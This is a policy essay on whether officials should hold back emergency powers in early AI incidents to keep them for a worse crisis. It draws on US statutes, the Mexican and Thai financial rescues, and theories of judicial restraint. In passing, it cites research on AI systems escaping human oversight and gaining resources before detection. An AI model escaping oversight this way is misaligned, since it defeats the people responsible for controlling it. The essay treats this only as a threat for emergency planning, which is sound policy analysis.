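# Whether officials should hold back emergency powers in early AI incidents to keep them for a worse crisis

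## The decision and the powers it concerns

Emergency powers are legal powers that governments keep for urgent threats. A health minister can close schools during an epidemic, and a president can direct factories in wartime. Governments have begun to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as another source of such threats. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models. Lawmakers, judges or voters who dislike how officials use such a power may take it away, leaving officials without it in a worse crisis.

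Suppose an official learns that criminals are using a popular AI model to break into hospital networks. The damage is limited. She can order the developer to shut off access today, and she thinks the order would work. She also expects angry customers, a lawsuit, legislative hearings and perhaps a new law that abolishes her power. If a far worse incident comes two years later, her successor may have no emergency power to use. She has to choose between issuing the order despite that risk and holding back while the break-ins continue.

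### Terms

An *emergency authority* is a legal power to act faster or further than normal procedure allows because of an urgent threat. *Curtailment* is when a legislature, a court or a popular vote removes or narrows that authority. *Restraint* is choosing not to use a power, or to use less of it, so that it stays available later.

An *early incident* is an AI-related event serious enough to raise the question of emergency action but short of catastrophe. A usable upper boundary comes from Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), who set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They find this consistent with both Californian law and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. The lower boundary is vaguer. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered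 through an incident regime*, would count any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", a written argument that its system poses no national security risk. That definition includes near misses, most of which would never make an official consider emergency powers.

A *graver crisis* is a possible later event in which the same power would prevent much more harm. *Under-response* is acting too late or too little, which allows harm that the power could have prevented.

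An early incident is easier to tell apart from a worse crisis afterwards than while it is happening, because what looks like an early incident may be the first hours of the worse crisis. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an AI system escaping human oversight should trigger an emergency response.

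Officials also hold back for reasons other than saving a power for later. They may doubt that the law allows the step, think it an unjustified intrusion on liberty, or fear that developers who expect a government rescue will take more risks. If an official would still hold back even if nobody could ever take the power away, she has a different reason from the one discussed here, and it should be judged on its own merits. The motives can overlap, since a court may strike down a legally doubtful order, with lasting effect on the power.

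### Federal powers in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and purpose-built shutdown powers exist only as proposals in Congress and California, so officials would have to use older statutes. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) named export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act among the most promising. They were assessing powers to track and license advanced models, which is slower work than stopping an incident, so their ranking is of little help in judging which of the three would work in an emergency.

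**Export controls.** The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its quickest instrument is the *is-informed letter*, which it uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) ties the power to issue them to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

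It is unclear how much of AI the export controls cover. They apply most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. But customers normally use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and Rozenshtein doubts that this remote use counts as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access by foreigners, which suggests that its members shared the doubt. Congress could just as easily narrow the 2018 Act. A court could rule that the Act does not cover remote use, although the Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review statute. An administration can also drop controls on its own, as when Commerce announced in May 2025 the end of the previous administration's rule on the spread of AI technology, which had briefly put model weights on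 the control list.

The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)**, passed in 1977, lets the President block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President could use it to cut a foreign group off from American models or computing services. It is poorly suited to incidents that an American model causes at home, and a developer might try to extend its exemption for informational materials to model weights or outputs. Congress can end a declared emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, so in practice ending one takes two-thirds of both chambers. Courts can also read the statute narrowly, as plaintiffs challenging its use for tariffs have asked them to do.

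The **Defense Production Act (DPA)**, also a presidential power, dates from the Korean War. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers, among other things, voluntary agreements with industry. None of these is a power to shut AI systems down. In an AI incident, the government might use Title I to get priority access to computing capacity or a security firm's engineers, and Title VII to bring rival developers into a joint response. The Biden administration also used the Act to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an executive order since rescinded. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the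 Act is an awkward fit for AI because Congress designed its core powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories.

The DPA is the easiest of the three to lose, because all but a few of its provisions expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the Act has always had a sunset clause. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the original seven titles expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The rest lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones during a lapse, though they can arguably still place orders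 under priority contracts already awarded.

The present expiry date is 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending bill moved it from 30 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and the President signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Congress may well extend the date again. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts either a large year-end package or another short extension, perhaps into January or March 2027.

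A longer renewal could come with conditions. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would renew the Act for five years but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. An AI incident would then qualify, in most cases, only if the President first declared a national emergency. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August, and it expires if the present Congress does not pass it. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so an official estimating the chance of curtailment has to predict the views of a legislature that has not yet met. The administration is still finding new uses for the Act. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that it invoked the Act in October to raise petrol and diesel output.

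### State, European and other powers

Governors hold emergency powers under state statutes written mostly with fires, floods and epidemics in mind. A governor who proclaims an emergency can usually issue binding orders, suspend regulations and take over private property within the state. Such an order could seriously affect a developer with offices or data centres there. The state legislature can normally end the emergency or rewrite the statute, and state courts can rule on its limits. Newer AI laws provide information that officials can use when exercising these powers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Zhang and colleagues add that generally only an act of Congress can override such state laws, despite a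 December 2025 presidential order against them.

The European Commission comes closest to having a power designed for AI incidents. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine providers that don't comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure is better suited to a dispute lasting weeks than one lasting hours. Early warning comes from a voluntary code of practice, which gives providers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The European Parliament and the member states could narrow the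 Commission's powers, but normally only if the Commission itself proposes it, a protection that no American agency has. The EU's Court of Justice can still annul the Commission's decisions.

China has gone furthest in planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and follows the four phases of China's general emergency law, from prevention to recovery. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues still find preparation for catastrophe underdeveloped, since most current rules address harmful content and ordinary security failures. The dilemma is weaker in China because the leadership that would use a power faces no independent legislature or electorate that could take that power away.

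Officials elsewhere may have few emergency powers to save. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) points out that AI matches none of the hazards in the Australian government's crisis framework. The nearest category, cyber incidents, covers damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon damages none of these. The law on critical infrastructure also does not specifically mention the computing that runs advanced models, and the article warns of a crisis with no clear authority to respond.

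British ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. They have no equivalent power designed for AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that the government promised AI regulation and then gave priority to American investment. They want governments to give AI safety institutes a formal crisis mandate that goes beyond advice and monitoring, and to agree in advance on the conditions that would trigger crisis powers.

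### Why the question is sharper for AI

Officials deciding whether to save a power for a worse flood or epidemic have long records of how often severe ones occur. The record for AI is short, and the hazard is changing. Ortega judged in early 2025 that AI systems on the market probably posed no threat to national security. Some fifteen months later, the Commerce Department cited national security when it acted against Anthropic's models. The company disputes the danger, but the sequence suggests how quickly the debate can change. If incidents come months apart and each is somewhat worse than the last, an official who is saving her power for a graver crisis faces the same choice repeatedly and may miss the right moment to use it. But short intervals also strengthen the case for restraint, because anger over a first use has less time to fade before the next incident.

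When an agency applies an old statute to a new technology, the first use also tests for the first time whether the statute covers it. Losing in court over a moderate incident could prevent the agency from using the power in a severe one. But the loss could also alert the legislature to the gap while there is time to fill it, whereas an untested power may fail when everyone is relying on it.

The third difference is that a power can become ineffective during a delay, even if the official keeps her full legal authority to use it. Once a model's weights have leaked or its developer has published them, anyone with enough computing capacity can run a copy, and no order to the developer can bring those copies back. Somani and colleagues see a similar limit for AI systems that escape control, where containment may fail if the system gains significant resources before anyone notices.

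### The argument for restraint

Stated in full, the case for holding back in an early incident rests on five premises:

1. Using the power now raises the risk of its curtailment.
2. Restraint lowers that risk.
3. A graver crisis is likely enough to plan for.
4. The power would matter in that crisis.
5. Once lost, the power could not be regained in time.

The argument needs all five premises. The first two are similar, but one can be true without the other. A legislature might punish heavy use and also let an unused power expire, as the DPA's sunset clause allows, in which case restraint helps less than the first premise suggests. The fourth premise depends on details such as whether the weights are still in one place. An official who accepts all five has a reason to hold back, but she must still weigh it against the harm of responding too weakly today.

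The fifth premise depends on the chance of *re-grant*, the restoration of a lost power or the creation of a new one once a crisis has begun. If legislators would restore the power within days, using it up early does little harm. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises weaken vetoes and speed up decisions, citing the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crash. They also find that such responses work best where institutions and expertise already exist. But these rules were meant to prevent the next disaster, and an official handling an AI incident needs a power that works during the current one. Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours of receiving Commerce's letter, and a legislature starting from nothing would struggle to act that quickly.

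## Judging whether using a power will lead to its loss

The argument for restraint assumes that using a power raises the risk of losing it. To judge that risk, an official has to know who could take the power away, how long they would need, and what would provoke them to try.

### The routes to curtailment

A legislature can rewrite the statute that grants the power, which is usually the slowest and most lasting way to restrict it. In the United States, a bill must pass both chambers and then be signed by the President or survive his veto, and presidents seldom sign away their own powers. Most bills fail long before they reach the President. The Congressional Research Service's *The Exchange Stabilization Fund of the U.S. Treasury Department* counts seven bills in the Congress of 1997–98 aimed at the fund behind the Treasury's 1995 rescue of Mexico, and none reached the floor. Permanent limits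 have a better chance when lawmakers are already revising the statute for another reason. When Congress rewrote that fund's statute in 1976 and 1977, after fixed exchange rates had collapsed, it also required the President to justify in writing any loan longer than six months. The DPA's expiry in December gives Congress a similar opportunity.

A *budget rider* is a condition that lawmakers attach to a spending bill. A rider could, for instance, forbid the Commerce Department to spend money on is-informed letters about AI models. Riders can pass more quickly than separate bills because Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and a President who dislikes a rider would have to veto the whole spending bill to stop it. Members angered by the use of a power in the spring can have a rider in law by the end of the year. Most riders expire with the fiscal year, so opponents of the power have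 to get them renewed annually.

Courts act only when someone sues, so losing a power in court depends on a party with enough at stake to pay for the case and on a plausible doubt about the statute. A ruling can come very quickly. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later. The challenge to the IEEPA tariffs took longer. A ruling lasts until the court overturns it or the legislature passes a new law.

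The steel case also shows what makes an official legally vulnerable. Covey's *Adventures in the Zone of Twilight* explains that the Court relied on the fact that Congress had recently considered and rejected giving presidents such a seizure power. Justice Jackson wrote in his concurrence that a President's authority is greatest when Congress has approved the action, and weakest when Congress has prohibited it or specifically refused to authorise it. He described cases where Congress has been silent as a "zone of twilight" between the two. An official who asks lawmakers for a power, fails to get it and acts anyway is therefore in the weakest legal position.

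Voters can sometimes remove a power directly. In May 2021, fourteen months after their governor first declared an emergency over COVID-19, Pennsylvanians approved constitutional amendments that end such declarations after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Such a vote takes a year or more to arrange and requires a grievance that much of the electorate feels personally. An order against one AI developer would rarely cause such a grievance, although a long outage of a model that millions of people use at work might. Federal officials don't face this risk because the United States does not hold national referendums.

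Officials can also stop using a power they still legally hold, because they fear how the legislature will react. A body's *institutional capital* is the public and political support that lets it take unpopular decisions and keep its powers. Officials who think they have used up too much of it may decide that using the power again is too risky. This can happen overnight, without a vote. It is also hard to detect from outside, because an official who fears lawmakers has good reason to give another explanation for her inaction.

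### The rescue of Mexico

In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso, investors pulled out their money, and the government came close to defaulting on billions of dollars of bonds. President Clinton asked Congress on 12 January 1995 for $40 billion in loan guarantees. Congress was still debating the request on 31 January, when he instead promised Mexico $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to protect the dollar. The fund earns its own income from interest and currency trading, so the Treasury can lend from it with the President's approval, without asking Congress for an appropriation.

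According to Covey, the leaders of both parties in both chambers signed a statement that Clinton had full authority to use the fund, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, called the decision courageous. Their support did little to calm other members, many of whom doubted that the loans were legal.

Officials had given reasons to doubt that the Treasury's fund could be used for the Mexican loans. Five days before the announcement, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was lobbying for the guarantees and told Congress they were necessary because neither the fund nor the Federal Reserve had the authority to do the job. In 1989 Treasury officials had told a House committee that a longer-term loan to Poland from the fund would be closer to foreign aid and that Congress should appropriate the money. *Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund to Provide Loans and Credits*,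 the Justice Department's legal opinion on the Mexican loans, noted that Congress had dropped the requirement to use the fund to stabilise the dollar in 1976. Covey reads the same amendment as a restriction and concludes that Clinton had neither statutory nor constitutional authority for the loans.

Congress began to retaliate within six months. In July 1995 the House voted to cut off further money for Mexico, but the attempt ultimately failed. In August the Senate passed an amendment from Alfonse D'Amato, the New York Republican who chaired its banking committee. That December, D'Amato (1995) complained in *The First Anniversary of the Mexican Peso Crisis* that the administration had "circumvented Congress". He said his amendment would stop the administration from using the fund again as "the President's personal piggybank".

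D'Amato's limits became law in November 1995 as a rider to the appropriations act for fiscal 1996, less than ten months after Clinton's announcement. Congress repeated them for fiscal 1997. They exempted the Mexican package itself, so they restrained only future rescues. The Congressional Research Service gives the main terms:

- For any loan to a foreign country of more than 60 days, the President had to certify to Congress that he projected no cost to the United States and that the money had an assured source of repayment.
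- Any loan to a foreign government of more than $1 billion for more than 180 days needed an act of Congress. The President could waive this rule by certifying in writing that a foreign financial crisis threatened US interests or the international financial system. Congress then had 30 days to block the waiver by joint resolution, which the President could veto.

The loans went well. Mexico drew $12 billion, of which $10.5 billion was due in two to five years, and had repaid everything by 16 January 1997. It had already repaid more than half by August 1996, shortly before Congress renewed the limits for a second year. Lawmakers had imposed the limits while the outcome was still unknown, and good news did not lead them to reverse themselves, so an official cannot count on success to protect her power. At most, success may have helped the limits to lapse on 30 September 1997, about eight months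 after the final repayment, and kept anyone from restoring them.

### The weaker response to Thailand

On 2 July 1997, with the limits still in force, Thailand ran short of foreign currency and let the baht fall. According to NBER's *Currency and Financial Crises*, the Thai government asked Japan and the United States for support later that month, and they told it to consult the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The IMF put together a rescue at a meeting in Tokyo on 11 August, offering $4 billion, which Japan matched. Six central banks in the region pledged another $5 billion. With contributions from China and the development banks, the package came to at least $16 billion, though the United States put in no money of its own.

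The United States was more involved than that suggests. In testimony that November, the Treasury Department (1997) said that the United States had agreed to help provide short-term money until the main loans arrived, but that Thailand never requested it. American officials also shaped the terms. According to the IMF's official history, Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary, insisted that Thailand publish the size of its hidden currency commitments, against the wishes of the Thai authorities and the first instincts of IMF staff.

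The D'Amato limits restricted American lending less than the IMF's history suggests. It states that the administration could not provide significant emergency financing without congressional approval. But under the terms given above, the Treasury could have lent Thailand up to $1 billion for any length of time allowed by the fund's own statute, or a larger sum for up to 180 days, if the President certified that repayment was assured. For a loan that exceeded both limits, he could have used the waiver, which Congress could have blocked only with enough votes to override a veto. The limits also expired about six weeks after the IMF's board approved the Thai programme, which was to pay out over 34 months, so an American contribution could arguably have started in October.

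But to use the waiver, the President would have had to declare in writing that Thailand's troubles threatened American interests or the world's financial system. The administration would have struggled to make that declaration in August 1997, when few people believed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Financial Turmoil, the IMF, and New Financial Architecture* (2000) reports that for the first year most economic experts seemed confident that the crisis would stay mainly in east and southeast Asia. Even in November, the Treasury told Congress that it foresaw no significant risk to American financial institutions. Declaring a global threat in August might also have frightened the investors the rescue was meant to reassure.

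There is also direct evidence that the administration feared a backlash in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Hopes ‘Worst Is Over’ in Asian Crisis*, from March 1998, reports that Treasury officials said so at the time of the Thai rescue. The IMF's history also describes the White House as unwilling to use political capital on it. Clinton's party controlled neither chamber, and he wanted Congress to approve new funding for the IMF, which a fight over Thailand might have endangered. On this account, the administration held back partly to protect a different measure, the IMF funding.

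Restraint failed to secure that measure in 1997. According to the Heritage Foundation's *IMF Reform?*, Congress attached language on abortion to $3.4 billion of IMF funding, the administration refused to accept it, and the funding fell through for the year. A dispute unrelated to Thailand or Mexico had delayed the funding the administration was trying to protect, and Congress approved new IMF money only in October 1998.

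Some observers explain the American decision without citing the limits or the fear. Fisher and O'Quinn (1998) wrote in *The United States and Thailand*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that the administration thought other countries were meeting Thailand's needs. In PBS's *the crash interview*, Jeffrey Garten, a former under secretary of commerce, blamed a faulty analogy with Mexico. He said the first reaction was that this was Mexico all over again, and Mexico had looked very bad before improving quickly. If he is right, the success of the earlier rescue contributed to the weak response in a way unrelated to curtailment.

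In his 2004 memoir, quoted in the IMF's history, Clinton regretted "not making at least a modest contribution" and counted the decision among the few policy errors that he and Robert Rubin, his Treasury secretary, had made. He did not claim that a contribution would have stopped the crisis. According to the IMF's history, the crisis was close to inevitable by March 1997, months before anyone asked Washington for money. The known harm from holding back was resentment in Thailand, an American ally. The administration tried to ease it in March 1998 with about $1.7 billion of trade finance and debt relief.

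### What changed when the limits lapsed

The Treasury returned to the fund soon after the limits expired. By early November 1997 it had offered Indonesia up to $3 billion as a second line of defence in case the main IMF programme proved too small. It pledged $5 billion to South Korea on a similar basis that December, and another $5 billion to Brazil in November 1998. None of the three countries drew on the money in the following months. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 1999 that Mexico was the only country to have borrowed from the fund since 1995. Henning's *The Exchange Stabilization Fund* describes the fund as deployed in Brazil and several Asian countries, presumably because it counts these pledges as deployments.

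The crisis also grew during those weeks, so the limits may not have been what was holding the Treasury back. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change of policy to the crisis spreading from Thailand to other countries. Congress had the same members in October as in August, and many of them remained hostile to the fund. In July 1998 the House voted on an amendment to cap the fund's loans at $250 million, which failed by 195 votes to 226. Sixteen members changing sides would have reversed the result. A year later the House rejected a requirement for congressional approval of loans above $1 billion, by 192 to 228.

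The hostility was present both times, so fear of it alone cannot explain why the Treasury refused Thailand but later made an offer to Indonesia. More likely, the limits made that fear harder to overcome. While they were in force, a large long-term loan would have required officials to declare a threat they did not yet see and challenge Congress to disagree. After the limits lapsed, the Treasury could make the offer without declaring a threat, and by then it did see one. The backlash over Mexico seems to have made officials wait for greater danger before acting. An emergency power that officials use only once a crisis has visibly spread is still worth having, but it is much less useful for containing a crisis early.

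### How unusual the Mexican loans were

Before 1995, the Treasury had used the same fund many times without provoking comparable limits. The Congressional Research Service lists every agreement since 1980, with the sums and repayment dates.

| | Agreements before 1995 | Mexico, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40, with 18 countries | 1 |
| Largest sum agreed | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Most lent under one agreement | $825 million | $12 billion |
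| Longest time to repayment | About 11 months; all others under 6 months | 22 months |

Taken at face value, 40 uses followed by no comparable limits suggest that the risk from an ordinary use was at most about 7 per cent, and probably much less. The figure is rough because the uses were not independent of one another. Six of them were loans to Brazil within about five months. But the record counts against the view that every use of an emergency power brings its loss nearer. It also makes divided government a poor explanation for what happened in 1995, because for most of the period before then, Republican presidents had lent from the fund while Democrats controlled the House.

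None of the 40 earlier agreements required a vote in Congress either, and lawmakers had accepted for years that the Treasury could lend modest sums for short periods without consulting them. In 1995, the President asked for their approval, met resistance and then did much the same thing without it. Marcy Kaptur, an opponent in the House, put the scale at 20 times any earlier use of the fund. Since the President went ahead without the approval he had sought and also used the fund on a larger scale, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

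The later promises to Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil provide a little more evidence. The Treasury made these large promises without a congressional vote, but it had not first tried and failed to get approval. The House came close to restoring limits but did not. This fits the idea that size alone creates a serious risk and that openly going around a reluctant legislature increases it. Members may also have been calmer because nobody had drawn the money.

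### Signs that a use will put the power at risk

The limits lawmakers passed are the best evidence of what they objected to. D'Amato's rider placed its heaviest requirements on loans that were both large and long, and barely restricted small, short ones. Scale and duration are therefore the best supported of the warning signs, and an official can check both before acting by comparing her order with the largest and longest earlier uses of the same power. If the government has previously shut off one model for two days, shutting one off for three is less likely to lead to the power's loss than cutting off every customer of a major developer until further notice. However, AI powers have few precedents, and the first heavy use may look extreme because there is nothing to compare it with.

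She should also look at what lawmakers have said about the power. If a committee is considering a bill to authorise the same step, or has recently rejected one, acting alone will look like defiance and be harder to defend in court. Support from party leaders offers less protection than it seems to. Clinton had written support from the leaders of both parties, but the rider still passed that year.

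Weak evidence of danger is a less certain sign that using a power will lead to its loss. Leaders of both parties accepted that Mexico's default would be serious, and Congress imposed limits anyway, so strong evidence doesn't guarantee that officials will keep a power. Weak evidence probably does more damage when an official must formally justify using a power, to a judge or in a written certification like the one Clinton would have needed for Thailand. This could often be a problem in AI incidents, because the developer may hold most of the relevant records and the government may be unable to publish its intelligence.

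Organised losers are people or companies that an order harms and that can fight back together. The Mexican loans created few of them, because the risk fell on taxpayers, who in the end lost nothing. Much of the early opposition came from legislators defending their control of spending. Henning (1999), in *Preserve the Exchange Stabilization Fund*, notes that several labour unions and lobbying groups later endorsed the amendment that the House narrowly rejected that year. An order to shut off a popular AI model would create organised losers on the first day, because the developer and its business customers would lose money, would know which official was responsible, and could afford to sue. An official using an AI power should therefore expect her first serious challenge to come in court, perhaps within weeks, and well before Congress could write a rider.

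## Judging whether an unused power will still be there

Holding back a power is worth the drawbacks only if doing so helps the power last and lawmakers could not quickly replace it once lost.

### Two pictures of institutional capital

People who advise restraint usually think of institutional capital as a stock of support that shrinks with each unpopular act. On this view, an official should let a moderate early incident pass. On the rival view, support grows when people see a body act successfully, and a body that never acts gives nobody a reason to defend it. The official should then use the power in the moderate incident, to show what it is for while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

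The fullest case for seeing power as a stock that use depletes comes from writing on the US Supreme Court. The Court has no troops and little money, so it relies on presidents, governors and legislators to carry out rulings they may hate. In a 1961 essay, *The Passive Virtues*, the law professor Alexander Bickel argued that the Court should often decline to rule on divisive questions. For example, it can find that the person suing has too little at stake or that the dispute has come too early, and so neither strike down the law nor approve it. Law & Liberty's *Why the Supreme Court Is Activating the Passive Virtues* reads this as advice to ration rulings on such questions, so that the Court has enough political capital left for an essential one.

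The best-known example, which Sunstein recalls in *The Supreme Court's Current Dilemma*, is the Court's refusal in the 1950s to rule on state bans on interracial marriage. The justices had little doubt about the principle, he writes, but the country was fighting over school desegregation and they did not want to inflame that conflict. The Court struck the bans down in 1967, about eleven years after it turned away a challenge to Virginia's. The justices still had the power when they wanted to use it, as Bickel's advice would lead us to expect. But nobody knows how much an earlier ruling would have harmed the Court, and the delay harmed the couples who lived under the bans in the meantime.

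Bickel left the timing to the justices' judgement. Jesse Choper, in *Judicial Review and the National Political Process* (1980), proposed a rule that the Court should stop deciding whether Congress had intruded on the powers of the states, or whether the President and Congress had intruded on each other's, since all of them can defend themselves politically. The Court could use the support it saved to protect individual rights, where unpopular minorities often have nobody else to turn to. Hovenkamp (1990), in *Book Review*, quotes Choper's conclusion that the Court "must ration its power of invalidation". Choper's evidence included widespread disobedience of the rulings against segregated schools and school prayer.

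Choper's rule is easier to apply to emergency powers than Bickel's because it depends on who else could deal with the incident, which an official can judge on the day. Waiting for something worse requires her to predict the future. Under Choper's rule, she would leave her emergency authority unused if the developer would suspend its model voluntarily or an ordinary court order would arrive in time, and use it for harm that nobody else could stop.

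### What the experience of courts suggests

William Lasser argued against the stock picture in *The Limits of Judicial Power* (1988), the book Hovenkamp was reviewing. He examined the periods when politicians were angriest with the Court, from the slavery dispute before the Civil War to the abortion rulings of his own time. He found that Congress's denunciations almost never led to practical limits, such as removing the Court's authority to hear certain appeals. Hovenkamp thought this evidence inconclusive. In the 1970s and 1980s, for instance, Republican presidents attacked the Court's liberal rulings, but Democrats dominated Congress and had little reason to help them.

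Even if Lasser was right about the Court, his finding is little reason for an agency to feel secure. Federal judges serve for life, and the Constitution protects their pay. But an agency's powers come from ordinary statutes, and Congress can restrict them in a spending bill, as it did within a year of the 1995 loans to Mexico.

Hovenkamp's own objections to the stock picture apply more widely. He pointed out that an act can increase a body's support as well as reduce it, and that declining to act can be the unpopular choice. In 1989 the Court upheld Missouri's restrictions on abortion, leaving a legislature's decision in place as advocates of restraint would advise. Polls that July suggested that most Americans disliked the ruling. An official who refuses to stop an AI incident that frightens the public could lose support in the same way.

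He also suggested that legislators may want a powerful Court because its rulings spare them from voting on politically dangerous subjects. Mark Graber's historical work, which SCOTUSblog calls a classic demonstration, showed that governing parties had often invited the Court to settle disputes they thought too risky to legislate on. Members of Congress may also want to avoid voting on whether to shut off a popular AI model. They could criticise the official who shuts it off and still prefer that she keep the power.

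Hovenkamp doubted that anyone could strictly verify the stock theory, because cause and effect are hard to separate in politics. Officials in many places defied the school rulings for years, yet the rulings survived. He thought this evidence was equally consistent with a weaker Court and a stronger one.

The political scientists James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence later tested part of the theory by surveying Americans in early 2001, soon after the Supreme Court had in effect settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. They found little if any loss of the Court's legitimacy, meaning people's willingness to keep the institution and its powers even when they dislike its decisions. People's existing loyalty to the Court seemed to affect their view of the ruling more than the ruling affected their loyalty. They also argued that paying attention to the Court tends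 to strengthen support for it, because it exposes people to the symbols of law. But Gibson later found that legitimacy did fall after the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. An institution with strong public support can apparently keep it through many unpopular acts, but not all.

An official with an AI power has no such reserve of long-standing public loyalty. Most people have never heard of the office that issues export licences, so a single unpopular order is more dangerous to her than to the Court. She also has little support to preserve by holding back, and may have to build it first.

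Officials find it difficult to earn support for an emergency power by using it, because a successful action often has no visible result. If an order prevents a cyberattack, customers notice the outage the order caused but not the attack it stopped. Mexico's early repayment of its emergency loans was about as visible as success gets, yet Congress still renewed its limits on such lending. Successful use therefore builds support only where an official can show people what she prevented.

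The constitutional scholar Gerald Gunther replied to Bickel in a 1964 article, *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"*. As FindLaw summarises his argument, a decision not to decide is still a decision, and a worse one for being covert. If an official quietly leaves a power unused, lawmakers cannot know that she is saving it and may conclude that nobody needs it, while judges may conclude that it never existed.

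### How disuse weakens a power in law

American courts treat long disuse of a power as evidence of whether a statute grants it. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether "air pollutant" in part of the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. If it did, the agency could require permits from millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, that had never needed them. According to the Court's later summary in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it had accepted that the agency's reading of the text was plausible but refused to uphold an "unheralded" power over a significant part of the economy. The same summary covers a 2021 ruling against an eviction ban that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had issued during COVID-19. The Court had objected to the ban's scale, its lack of precedent, and Congress's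 failure to extend it a second time.

The rule behind these cases is the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it takes a step of extraordinary economic or political significance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the doctrine is more likely to apply when an agency discovers a transformative new power in a long-standing statute. An order under one of the older statutes to stop a widely used AI model could fit that description.

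The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an emergency statute when it ruled on the IEEPA tariffs. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

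The majority relied mainly on the statute's wording. IEEPA lets a President "regulate", "block" or "prohibit" imports, among other actions, but it does not mention tariffs or duties, and none of the listed powers raises revenue. When Congress has delegated its tariff power in other statutes, it has done so expressly and set limits. The majority added that no earlier President had found a tariff power in IEEPA, which they called "strong evidence that it does not exist".

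Chief Justice Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that does not bind other courts because only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined it. He applied the major questions doctrine, called the half-century without IEEPA tariffs "telling", and rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes deserve an exception. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He thought "regulate" plainly included tariffs and the doctrine did not apply.

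Disuse probably did not decide the case, since the majority had strong textual arguments without it. But the three justices who saw no need for the major questions doctrine still joined the passage that treats disuse as strong evidence. An official therefore can't assume that only the doctrine's supporters will treat disuse as evidence that she lacks a power.

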